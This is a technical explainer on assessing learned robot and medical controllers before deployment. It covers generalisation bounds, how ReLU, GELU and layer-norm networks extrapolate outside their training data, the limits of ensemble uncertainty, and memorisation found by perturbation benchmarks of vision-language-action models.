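# Learned controllers outside their training data, and the performance guarantees needed before deployment

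## What a learned controller is and what must be judged before it is deployed

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to data to map observations to actions. Roboticists also call it a policy. The observations may be camera images, distances from a depth sensor or a patient's glucose readings, and the actions may be wheel speeds, joint movements or insulin doses. Engineers use learned controllers when nobody can write rules by hand for every situation.

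Training makes a learned controller's outputs correct, or nearly correct, on the training data. The controller still returns an action on inputs unlike that data, but nothing in ordinary training makes that action a good one. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, identifies this as the source of the danger and concludes that errors should be expected outside the training data. Anyone approving such a controller must use a finite record of its behaviour to judge how it will behave in untested cases.

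### A vehicle that steers between obstacles

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, simulated a two-wheeled vehicle, half a metre wide, that drives at a constant 2.5 metres per second through a field of upright cylinders. Each field holds 20 to 40 cylinders, 5 to 20 centimetres in radius, at random positions between three walls. A depth sensor measures the distance to the nearest surface, up to five metres away, along each of 20 rays spread over 120 degrees. Twenty times a second, the controller receives these 20 distances and returns one number, which turns the vehicle by setting the difference between the two wheel speeds.

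This controller is about as simple as a learned controller can be. It takes the inverse of each distance, so that near obstacles give large numbers, multiplies each inverse by a weight and adds up the results. If one obstacle is a metre away on the right and another is four metres away at the matching angle on the left, the right-hand obstacle contributes four times as much to the sum, and the vehicle turns left. Fitting the controller means choosing the 20 weights. A neural network doing the same job could have millions of weights and work from camera images, but an assessor would have to ask the same questions about it.

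### Fitting a controller to data

One way to choose the weights is behaviour cloning, which starts from demonstrations: recorded sequences of observations and actions from an expert. For the vehicle, a skilled driver would steer by remote control while a computer logs the distances and the steering command at every step. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, reduce the rest of the procedure to picking a form for the function, picking a loss that measures how far its actions lie from the expert's, and adjusting the weights until the loss is as small as possible. With squared error as the loss, cloning minimises

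$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert \pi_w(o_j)-a_j\rVert^2,$$

where $\pi_w$ is the controller with weights $w$, $M$ is the number of recorded steps, and $o_j$ and $a_j$ are the observation and the expert's action at step $j$. This is ordinary supervised learning, the method that also fits a classifier to labelled photographs. Collisions appear nowhere in the formula.

Reinforcement learning does not use the expert's actions. The controller acts, often in simulation, a reward signal scores the results, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that earns a higher total reward. People still have to design the reward, and Gammelli and colleagues warn that optimisation can exploit it in ways its designers did not want. The reward may also come late. A turn can lead to a collision two seconds later, and the algorithm has to work out which action caused it.

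Engineers often combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe HIL-SERL, a robot-learning system that started from 20 to 30 demonstrations and continued with reinforcement learning while people stepped in to correct it. Its mean success rate was 100 per cent, compared with 49.7 per cent for the imitation baseline. In one experiment, Majumdar and colleagues used a simpler method related to reinforcement learning. They tested 50 candidate sets of weights in every training field, recorded the collisions and favoured the candidates that collided least.

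### Acting in a closed loop

A controller works in a closed loop, in which each action changes the next observation, whereas a photograph classifier's output has no effect on which photograph comes next. If the vehicle turns a little late, the next 20 distances differ from those that would have followed a turn made on time. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that, with cloning, one early error can carry the machine into situations that the expert's recordings hardly cover, where it is more likely to err again. This growth of small errors is called compounding error. The loop also gives the controller a chance to correct a deviation after each new observation, but only if the weights produce a sensible correction in that state.

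Designers can choose how often a controller uses a new observation. Many current robot controllers return a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and execute all of it before using a new observation. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained controllers for simulated robot arms on a practically unlimited stream of demonstrations. On two tasks, the versions that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while versions that committed to 25 actions, or half a second of motion, did far better. An assessor should therefore test a controller with the chunk length it will have in use, because chunk length can determine whether a controller trained on the same demonstrations works.

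The quantity cloning minimises may therefore be a poor guide to success. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked 27 controllers for simulated manipulation tasks by squared action error on demonstrations held out from training, and by success in actual runs. The rank correlation was −0.61, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. Among five controllers that differed only in the amount of training data, it was +0.90, so those with lower error tended to succeed less often. Part of the explanation is that much of a demonstration is free movement, where many different motions would work, whereas success depends on a brief moment such as the grasp. When Huang and colleagues counted errors only in those moments, and aligned the predicted actions with the way a robot would execute them, the overall correlation improved to −0.87. The resulting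 ranking is useful for choosing between versions of a controller, but it does not measure how often the best version fails.

### Cost, risk and the generalisation gap

For a failure rate the score has to attach to whole runs. A cost is a number from 0 to 1 that scores one run of the controller. For the vehicle it is 1 if a collision occurs within 100 steps, or five seconds, and 0 otherwise. A case is everything outside the controller that settles how the run goes, here the layout of the cylinders. The training distribution is the probability distribution that produced the training cases, here the random generator that places the cylinders. Write $D$ for this distribution, $E$ for a case and $C(\pi,E)$ for the cost of controller $\pi$ in that case. The true risk is the average cost over everything the distribution can produce,

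$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{E\sim D}\,[C(\pi,E)],$$

and the empirical risk is the average over a finite set $S$ of $N$ cases that somebody has tried,

$$\hat R_S(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(\pi,E_i).$$

*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the generalisation gap as the true risk minus the empirical risk on the training cases. The true risk can't be measured directly, because that would take a run in every field the generator could make. The paper therefore gives the usual estimate of the gap, which replaces the true risk with the function's risk on a separate test set from the same distribution.

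Suppose a large network steers the vehicle through its 100 training fields and collides in 2 of them, an empirical risk of 2 per cent. Engineers then generate 1,000 fresh fields with the same generator, and the vehicle collides in 150. The best estimate of the true risk is 15 per cent, with a sampling error of about two points, and the generalisation gap is about 13 points. The network has overfitted, meaning that training has adjusted its weights to chance details of those 100 layouts that do not recur in others. The 2 per cent figure is a correct count, but it understates the true risk because training selected the weights for doing well on exactly those fields. The estimate from the fresh fields avoids this bias because they were not used to select the weights.

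Reinforcement learning researchers were slow to test agents on situations withheld from training. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) criticized the most common benchmarks for using the same environments for training and testing. It introduced CoinRun, a game with generated levels, so that researchers could train on one set of levels and test on another. The agents overfitted to a surprising extent, and they needed many more training levels than earlier work had used before they performed well on new ones. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites an earlier experiment in which only the randomly drawn starting states were split into training and test sets. Overfitting appeared there too, although both sets came from the same distribution.

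Overfitting in this sense concerns control cost, and action-prediction error can rise even as control performance improves. Park and Levine followed two controllers through training, long past the step at which action-prediction loss on held-out data was lowest. The loss kept growing, which textbooks treat as a sign of overfitting, but task success generally did not fall. It ended well above its level at the step with the lowest loss, where an engineer relying on that loss would have stopped training.

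Scoring whole runs also helps meet a requirement of most statistical guarantees, that cases be independent and come from one distribution. Successive observations within a run depend on one another, but the fields are independent. Majumdar and colleagues therefore treat the field as the input, the entire run as the output and the collision as the loss, so theorems about supervised learning apply to controllers without change. The loss then includes the effect of errors that compound during a run, which a guarantee about average action error on the expert's observations would leave out.

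### New cases and new kinds of case

The question of whether a controller generalises has two meanings. One is how well it performs on new cases from its training distribution, such as a new obstacle field from the same generator. The other is what it does in cases that distribution never produces, such as a pillar a metre thick, a sheet of glass that the depth sensor misses, or a walking pedestrian.

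For new cases from the same distribution, engineers can use a generalisation bound. This is an upper limit on the true risk, computed from data, that holds with a stated probability over the draw of that data. They can derive one from fresh test trials or from the training cases themselves. Majumdar and colleagues used 1,000 training fields to obtain a limit of 12.1 per cent on the vehicle's collision rate, with 99 per cent probability. They needed only independent samples from the generator, not a description of it.

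No such calculation, by itself, covers the pillar or the pedestrian. Suppose two controllers return identical actions in every field the generator can make, but one of them steers straight at anything more than a metre wide. Their true risks are equal, because the true risk averages only over fields the generator makes. Any bound on one controller's risk therefore holds for the other, and more data from the same generator would tighten the bound without helping to tell them apart. Rare cases pose a milder version of this problem. If one field in a thousand contains a dead end, crashing in every dead end adds only a tenth of a percentage point to a controller's risk.

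A learned controller can perform much worse outside its training data. Gao and colleagues report that a controller trained in an exact virtual copy of a cabinet succeeded in every simulated trial but in only 25 per cent of real ones. Training on many similar but inexact virtual cabinets raised the success rate in real trials to 90 per cent, presumably because the real cabinet was then closer to the range of the training cases. Widening the data is not always enough. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared several robot controllers on real hardware with changed backgrounds, added distractor objects and unfamiliar objects to handle. All of them had low success rates with the unfamiliar objects.

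Success under one change also does not guarantee success under another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates five things that can differ between training and use: the starting state, the way observations arise, the way the machine carries out the chosen action, the physics, and the reward. For the vehicle, changes to the first four might be a start facing a wall, dirt on the sensor, a worn motor and a wet floor. The ranking of learning methods varied with the component that changed, and no method was best under all changes. None of the studies the paper reviewed had tested a change in the observations or in the execution of actions. Calling a controller "robust" therefore means little without saying which changes it was tested under.

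Whether something is a new case or a new kind of case depends on the distribution. If the generator had occasionally placed metre-thick pillars, they would be new cases and the bound would cover them. Outside a simulator there is no generator to inspect. The distribution is whatever the data collection sampled, perhaps one city's streets over one summer, and an assessor has to reconstruct it from the records before anyone can tell whether the intended use falls within it.

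### Risk scores in medicine

A clinical risk score uses a patient's record to estimate a probability, for instance that the patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next few hours. The score alone is not a controller, because it doesn't act on the patient. But when the score exceeds a threshold set by the hospital, it triggers an alert, a nurse responds, and a doctor may order antibiotics. The treatment changes the patient's next blood pressure reading, which is used to calculate the next score. The score, the threshold and the staff's response therefore form a closed loop that acts on the patient.

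Accuracy on past records is therefore relevant evidence, much like action error for the vehicle, but it doesn't measure outcomes for the patient, such as late or needless treatment. The hospital can change those outcomes without changing the model, by moving the alert threshold or by sending so many alerts that staff stop responding. Acting on alerts also distorts later data, because a patient whom an alert saved from sepsis looks like a false alarm in the records. In some medical applications, the output is the treatment itself, so the terms used for the vehicle apply directly. One example is glucose control, which Kang includes among the test problems for a method that keeps controllers near their training data.

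### The order of the judgement

An assessor should start with checks that are easy to run and can rule out a controller early. The first is to give the network inputs unlike its training data and inspect the outputs, which requires no vehicle or patient. The next is a test for memorisation, because a controller that replays its demonstrations can look excellent in conditions close to them. The controller then has to run in closed loop, where small errors can grow. A bound on the risk is worth computing only after these tests, because it applies to one finished controller and must be recomputed after any retraining. The bound holds for the distribution behind the data, so the assessor must then allow for differences between that distribution and the conditions of use. The decision to deploy comes last, and it depends as much on the harm a failure would do as on how often failures occur.

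## Checking what the network does on inputs unlike its training data

A trained network is a fixed formula. It multiplies the input numbers by weights, adds constants, applies a simple function called an activation to each result, and repeats this layer by layer. It gives an output for any input of the right size, whether a photograph of a road or random noise, and no step compares the input with the training data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, point out that the network performs the same operation on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, so the form of the output doesn't show which kind of input produced it. The output far from the training data depends largely on the network's architecture, which an assessor can inspect.

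### Straight lines beyond the data

The most studied activation is the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit in a ReLU network is therefore either on, passing its weighted sum along unchanged, or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a chain of multiplications and additions, and such a chain collapses into a single linear formula,

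$$f(x)=Vx+a,$$

where the matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ depend only on the pattern. The network is thus piecewise linear: it divides the space of inputs into regions with flat sides and applies one linear formula in each. The number of regions is finite. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that if an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on the output follows a straight line.

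Braking distance shows how a network can make dangerous errors outside its training data. Suppose a car slows at a constant 6 metres per second squared, so its braking distance from speed $v$ is $v^2/12$ metres, and engineers fit a ReLU network to data for speeds up to 30 m/s (108 km/h). In an idealised case, the network matches the curve up to 30 m/s and then continues along the tangent. At 30 m/s the distance is 75 metres and the slope is $v/6$, or 5 metres for each extra metre per second. At 60 m/s the network therefore predicts $75+5\times30=225$ metres, but the true distance is 300 metres. A car that began braking 225 metres from an obstacle would hit it at 30 m/s.

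The shortfall at speed $v$ is $(v-30)^2/12$ metres, which is only 75 centimetres at 33 m/s, so the controller would probably pass a test slightly beyond its training data.

More data from the same range of speeds would not help. Rocha and colleagues fitted small ReLU networks to $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Going from five training points to 150, the most they tried, cut the error inside that interval to about an eighth, but the number of bends in the fitted line rose only from 10 to 12. The extra points mainly helped training to place the bends, and the line was still straight beyond the last one.

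That a ReLU network ends in straight lines follows from its architecture, but the architecture alone does not determine how soon, or with what slope. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a result about both for networks with two layers, trained with squared error. Take any direction $v$ from the origin and move out along it to the point $tv$. The slope of the network's output over a further step $h$ approaches a constant $\beta_v$, and

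$$\left|\frac{f((t+h)v)-f(tv)}{h}-\beta_v\right|<\varepsilon$$

once $t$ is of order $1/\varepsilon$. Halving the permitted deviation therefore means going about twice as far out. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps, a standard idealisation known as the neural tangent kernel regime. Real networks of various depths and widths behaved in the same way in experiments, and almost immediately outside the data: straight lines fitted to their predictions always had an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

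Extrapolating in a straight line is correct for some targets. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks could extrapolate linear functions and, with suitable training settings, the sum of absolute values, which is linear along every direction from the origin. The networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. For linear targets, a second theorem guarantees success, given enough examples, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input was constant throughout training or some inputs had only one sign. An assessor should therefore look for inputs that never varied during training, such as a road-friction reading recorded only on dry days.

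Engineers can sometimes choose inputs that make the target linear, but only if they know the physics beforehand. For example, braking distance is linear in $v^2$, so if they supply $v^2$ in place of $v$, a network that extends the line correctly will also be right at 60 m/s.

*Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves a more general guarantee for targets that are holomorphic functions, which are smooth enough to be described around each point by a convergent power series. For suitable polynomial or network models, the error keeps shrinking as training data accumulate, even when all the test inputs lie outside the training range. How far outside they can lie depends on how smooth the target is. Many solutions of physical equations are holomorphic, but the best steering command often is not, because it jumps from left to right as an obstacle crosses the vehicle's path.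 The theorem is therefore a reason to trust extrapolation only when there are grounds for the smoothness assumption other than the fit to the training data.

### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the margin $m$ between the scores, and the favoured class gets probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose a network classifies a sensor reading as "obstacle" rather than "clear" with a margin of 2, which gives a confidence of 0.88. If the reading is already in an outermost region and the constant term is negligible, multiplying the reading by ten also multiplies the margin by ten, to 20. The confidence rises to 0.999999998, although scaling the reading adds no evidence that an obstacle is there.

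Hein and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Scaling up almost any input to a ReLU classifier drives its confidence in some class towards 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in the same region, a condition that an ordinary trained network is very unlikely to violate. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only means that the input must be scaled up further to produce the same confidence. Refusing to act below a confidence threshold fails too, because with enough scaling the confidence exceeds any threshold below 1.

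Large scalings do occur in practice. For example, recording a glucose reading in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre would multiply it by about 18. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because camera pixels have a fixed maximum value. The effect also depends on the type of model. Radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from stored points, give every class nearly equal probability far from the data.

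Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to assign equal probability to every class on noise, including noise altered to raise the classifier's confidence as much as possible. This greatly lowered confidence on noise and unrelated photographs, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar. The method does not guarantee low confidence on other unfamiliar inputs.

### Networks that level off or return a constant

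Many current networks use smooth activations instead of ReLU. Rocha and colleagues fitted $x^2$ on the same interval with two of these, sigmoid and GELU. A sigmoid unit flattens out in both directions, and the sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A GELU unit, common in transformers, is flat on one side and rises on the other. Training had produced some units that rise to the left and some that rise to the right, so the GELU network grew without limit on both sides. At $x=200$ and $x=-200$ it returned roughly 1,100 and 1,180, where the correct value is 40,000. Of 15 GELU networks, 14 grew on both sides. In the other, which had the worst fit among networks of its width, every unit rose in the same direction.

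Extrapolation also depends on whether a network has a layer norm, which rescales the numbers inside it to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the expected output bounded, however extreme the input. In the paper's tests on sine, linear and quadratic targets, the outputs of small finite networks also levelled off. Its motivating example is a robot arm whose camera records brighter pixels than any in training, where an unbounded network might command a dangerous voltage. A limit on the output is useful there, but it could make predictions of braking distance less accurate. An output that levelled off near 75 metres would be 225 metres short at 60 m/s, three times the error of the straight line.

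With images and text, a network's predictions often move closer to a constant as the test data departs further from the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern from a study of eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. The constant was near the best single output a network could give if it ignored the input, which for squared error is the average training label. Kang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals because they line up poorly with the weights. The constants added at each layer then dominate the output. The pattern had exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

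This evidence qualifies the theorem on confidence, because a classifier becomes less confident as its output moves towards the class frequencies in its training data. Rocha and colleagues expect a network's output to diverge when the network has few inputs, no normalisation and an unbounded numerical output, and to return to the constant when the inputs have many dimensions or the architecture limits the output. They also warn that people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurd one.

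Whether the constant is safe depends on what the network learned to predict. Kang and colleagues set up a task with a reward of 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more as the images became noisier, because its constant prediction gave abstaining the highest reward. An ordinary classifier, for which abstaining was never the correct label, almost never abstained.

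For a controller cloned with squared error, the corresponding constant is the average recorded action. If the demonstrations for the obstacle-avoiding vehicle contained as many left turns as right turns, the average would be close to straight ahead, which is the wrong response to an unfamiliar pillar in its path. Kang and colleagues left imitation learning to future work, so this prediction still needs to be tested on each controller.

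### What counts as extrapolation

So far "outside the data" has meant something obvious, such as a speed above 30 m/s, but the boundary is harder to draw when there are many input variables. A common definition is that a network extrapolates when an input lies outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points, and interpolates otherwise. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that by this definition nearly every new input with more than about 100 dimensions requires extrapolation.

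Balestriero and colleagues start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the earlier ones unless their number exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$, which is 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. They found the same pattern in real data when they took the internal features of a trained image network and checked how many ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90 per cent with 10 randomly chosen features, 26 per cent with 20, and 1 per cent with 30. Such networks still classify many test images correctly, so lying outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a prediction will be wrong.

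Earlier papers had reached part of this conclusion. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that generalising in many dimensions requires going outside the convex hull of the training data, even when test and training cases share a distribution, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary. *Over-parameterization* (2022) adds that image classifiers extrapolate significantly, but only to a limited extent.

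By this argument, the hull is useless for flagging unfamiliar high-dimensional inputs, since it would flag almost every ordinary camera frame. The hull can also miss real gaps. If the braking data covered 0 to 10 m/s and 20 to 30 m/s, a speed of 15 m/s would be inside the hull with no data near it. For judging a controller, it is better to define extrapolation as producing output for inputs outside the region the data cover. Checking for it means asking how far away the nearest similar cases are and in which quantities they differ. A new obstacle field from the training generator can fall outside the hull and still be an ordinary new case, so a generalisation bound applies to it.

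### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

One proposed remedy for false confidence is a deep ensemble, in which several networks are trained from different random starting weights and their disagreement is used as a measure of uncertainty. A Bayesian network instead represents a probability distribution over weights and averages the predictions of many settings drawn from it. Both methods are meant to produce predictions that agree where the training data constrain the networks and diverge elsewhere. Neither method compares a new input with the training inputs, so engineers have to verify by experiment that disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) explains for networks that stand in for engineering simulations.

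Using several networks instead of one often helps on inputs unlike the training data. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) artificially degraded 271 brain-tumour scans. The confidence of a single network barely moved, while disagreement among three networks rose by about 23 per cent under severe uneven brightness and 31 per cent under severe blur. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to score sleep stages in ordinary mice, then tested nine methods on naturally occurring shifts: mice with narcolepsy, recordings from other laboratories, and rats. Averaging over models generally improved both accuracy and calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. The best methods combined independently trained networks.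 In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025), an ensemble of 40 small networks was more accurate outside the training region than the other two network methods.

Even the best available method can give inaccurate confidence estimates. On ordinary test photographs, an ensemble in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) was 95 per cent accurate, with a calibration error of 0.007, meaning that its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. On severely corrupted photographs, it was still the best of the four methods compared, but its accuracy was 57.5 per cent and its calibration error was 0.206, or about 21 percentage points.

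The worst failures come from errors that all members of an ensemble share. Five ReLU networks fitted to the braking data would all continue a similar line, so at 60 m/s they might all predict between 220 and 230 metres, which is about 75 metres too short. When Rocha and colleagues tested an ensemble on an inverse-square target, its disagreement outside the data was only 9 per cent of its error. Disagreement measures how much predictions vary from one trained network to another, so it leaves out any bias the networks have in common (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025, *Position*). In an example from that paper, an ensemble missed a rapidly changing part of a curve and its members still agreed.

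More elaborate Bayesian calculations do not reliably fix this. *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) trained networks on the middle of a one-dimensional curve and tested them beyond both ends. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally demanding sampling method with stronger theoretical backing than the usual approximations, gave the most accurate predictions. In wide networks, however, its uncertainty ranges contained almost none of the true values. Mean-field variational inference, an approximation that needs less computation, gave better uncertainty estimates. With 200 hidden units, neither method's uncertainty rose outside the training data as it should have.

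Disagreement between separately trained copies of a network can also shrink as the network gets larger, even if its predictions don't improve. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that as networks trained on handwritten digits became wider, they disagreed less on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. This may be because a wide network already averages over many internal parts, so separately trained copies come out more alike. The wider networks were still slightly better at ranking pictures of clothing as less familiar than digits. But because their disagreement was lower overall, a threshold set on a small network may miss every unfamiliar input on a larger one.

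On this evidence, high disagreement is a good reason to distrust an output, but low disagreement does little to show that the output is reliable. The same caution applies to runtime monitors that act on these signals.

### Probing a given controller

An assessor needs the network, a sample of its training inputs and the code that prepares inputs for it, which may clip or rescale extreme values. For each input, the assessor should compare the range in the training data with the range the hardware can produce, and note whether the input stayed constant in training. The assessor can then use the activations, the normalisation layers and any limit on the output to estimate whether the output will keep changing linearly outside the training range, level off or drift towards the average action.

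In the basic test, called a sweep, the assessor takes a recorded observation, moves one quantity in small steps from the middle of its range past the edge of the training data to the hardware limit, and plots the network's action and any confidence value it outputs. The assessor can work out the result by hand for the vehicle with 20 weights, where an obstacle at 10 centimetres contributes ten times as much to the steering command as the same obstacle at one metre. Sweeps should also change several quantities together, because the training data may include high speeds and wet roads but never both at once.

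Where the right answer is known, as with braking distance, the plot shows the error directly. Otherwise, the assessor can withhold part of the data from training and use it to check the network's predictions. Suppose engineers retrain the braking network on speeds up to 25 m/s and test it between 25 and 30. If its predictions continue in a straight line along the tangent at 25 m/s, they will be only 2.1 metres short at 30 m/s, which is easy to mistake for noise. The way the error grows is more informative than its size. It is 0.1 metres at 26 m/s, 0.3 at 27 and 0.75 at 28, increasing with the square of the amount by which the speed exceeds 25 m/s. The engineers should repeat the retraining from several random starts, since the training data don't determine the network's predictions outside their range.

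The assessor can also use the withheld data to test any uncertainty estimate. If the controller gives 95 per cent ranges, the assessor can count how many true values fall inside them. If it is an ensemble, the assessor can divide the disagreement between its members by the actual error. The decision to deploy should not rely on ranges that contain only half the true values, or on disagreement a tenth the size of the error.

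Finally, the assessor should supply inputs for which no action is right, such as a blank camera frame, shuffled pixels or readings in the wrong units. The controller's confidence should fall. If its action moves close to the average training action, it is probably returning a constant output, and the assessor has to decide whether that output would be safe in unfamiliar situations. If the developers trained the network on noise images, the test needs other unfamiliar inputs. Any dangerous output within the hardware's range is a reason to limit the inputs, retrain the controller or reject it. Sweeps that find no dangerous output are much weaker evidence of safety, because 20 inputs with ten values each already give $10^{20}$ combinations, too many to test.

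## Finding out whether the controller has memorised its demonstrations

Sweeps test a controller on inputs outside its data, but a controller can also fail in scenes that look ordinary. Suppose a robot arm learns to put a soup can in a basket from 50 recordings, all with the can in the same spot. The controller could learn to find the can in the camera image and reach for it, or it could learn to repeat the recorded motion without using the image. Both rules give the same actions on every recording, so they have the same training loss, and nothing in the data favours the one the engineers wanted. Their actions differ only when the can is somewhere else.

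Researchers call reliance on an accidental regularity of this kind shortcut learning. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, measure the opportunity for it with mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose two laboratories each supply half of a dataset. They share no camera viewpoints and no object positions, and within each laboratory the two vary independently. The mutual information between viewpoint and position, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is then

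$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ is the variety of viewpoints and positions within the laboratories, measured in bits and added up. If each laboratory used one viewpoint and one position, $C$ is 0 and $\bar I$ is 1. The viewpoint alone reveals where the object is, and a controller never has to look for it. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common positions in each laboratory, $C$ is 8 and $\bar I$ falls to a third. Recording the same scenes more often leaves $C$ unchanged, so it doesn't weaken the shortcut.

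### Copying a correlate of the expert's action

Some shortcuts rely on a misleading cue that the expert's own actions cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the indicator is on. This fits the recordings well, but on the road the indicator stays off until the car brakes, so it cannot prompt the network to start braking for a pedestrian. The same network drives well when trained with the dashboard covered.

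De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in several control tasks and video games. Networks with and without this addition reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to control the task equally well, or never did. In Pong, they had lower held-out error than the other networks but also scored lower. The paper cites an earlier driving experiment with the same pattern, in which a network given the car's past path predicted the expert better but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 without the path. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes copying the previous action as a widespread form of the problem.

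Held-out demonstrations cannot expose causal confusion, because the false cue accompanies the expert's action in them too. Detecting it requires an intervention. De Haan and colleagues train a network that can act on any chosen subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by running the candidates or by asking the expert about states where the candidates disagree. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) change only the state in which a run starts, and use the results to mask inputs that do not influence the expert. An assessor can usually change the starting state without an expert present.

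### Benchmarks that change one factor at a time

The largest body of evidence on memorisation concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return robot motion. Developers have mostly compared them on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 130 tasks and 50 human demonstrations per task, with nearly the same layout in every demonstration of a task. *APT* (2026) points out that training and evaluation use the same tasks, objects and wording. Only the starting positions differ, and by too little for a person to notice. A generalisation bound computed from LIBERO's starting positions would be valid, but it could be used to approve a controller that never locates the object.

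*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept LIBERO's scenes and changed one factor at a time: the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. It tested OpenVLA, an openly released model, and π0 and π0.5, two models from the company Physical Intelligence. All three score above 90 per cent on the original LIBERO. OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0 when objects were moved or the task was changed. π0.5 had the highest score with moved objects, 38 per cent in one of the four groups of tasks.

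The models' failures suggest that they were replaying memorised motions. Zhou and colleagues put a can of soup where a bottle of salad dressing had been and asked for the dressing, and the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the empty spot where it had stood. When they gave a string of random letters as the instruction, the arm still fetched the salad dressing.

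In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Modest changes to the camera viewpoint or the arm's starting pose cut success rates from about 95 per cent to below 30 per cent. π0's success rate fell from 94.2 per cent to 15.8 per cent when the camera was moved, and to 6.6 per cent when the arm started in a different pose. Changes to lighting and background usually reduced success less.

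Rewording the instruction also lowered success relatively little. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, was robust to rewording because it hardly used the instruction, not because it had a good grasp of language. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, the model did about as well on one group of tasks as it did with the words. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original object.

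The label on a factor can also mislead. π0 kept 70 per cent success under what LIBERO-Plus calls changes of layout, but none under LIBERO-PRO's changes of position. The LIBERO-Plus figure combines adding clutter, which did π0 little harm, with moving the target, which did much more. LIBERO-PRO's test also swaps the target with another object, so an arm that returns to the target's old position reaches for the wrong object.

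### Recalling a place from the scene or from the words

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where the gripper first closed in runs of six models. When the target was swapped to a different position, five models closed the gripper almost exclusively at its training position. π0.5 usually did so too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. This test alone can't show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm there, because both are associated with the same place. To separate the two, the researchers kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object. Three models went to the scene's usual target, whatever the instruction. π0, π0.5 and a third model from the same family used the instruction to recall a location, going to where the newly requested object had stood in training.

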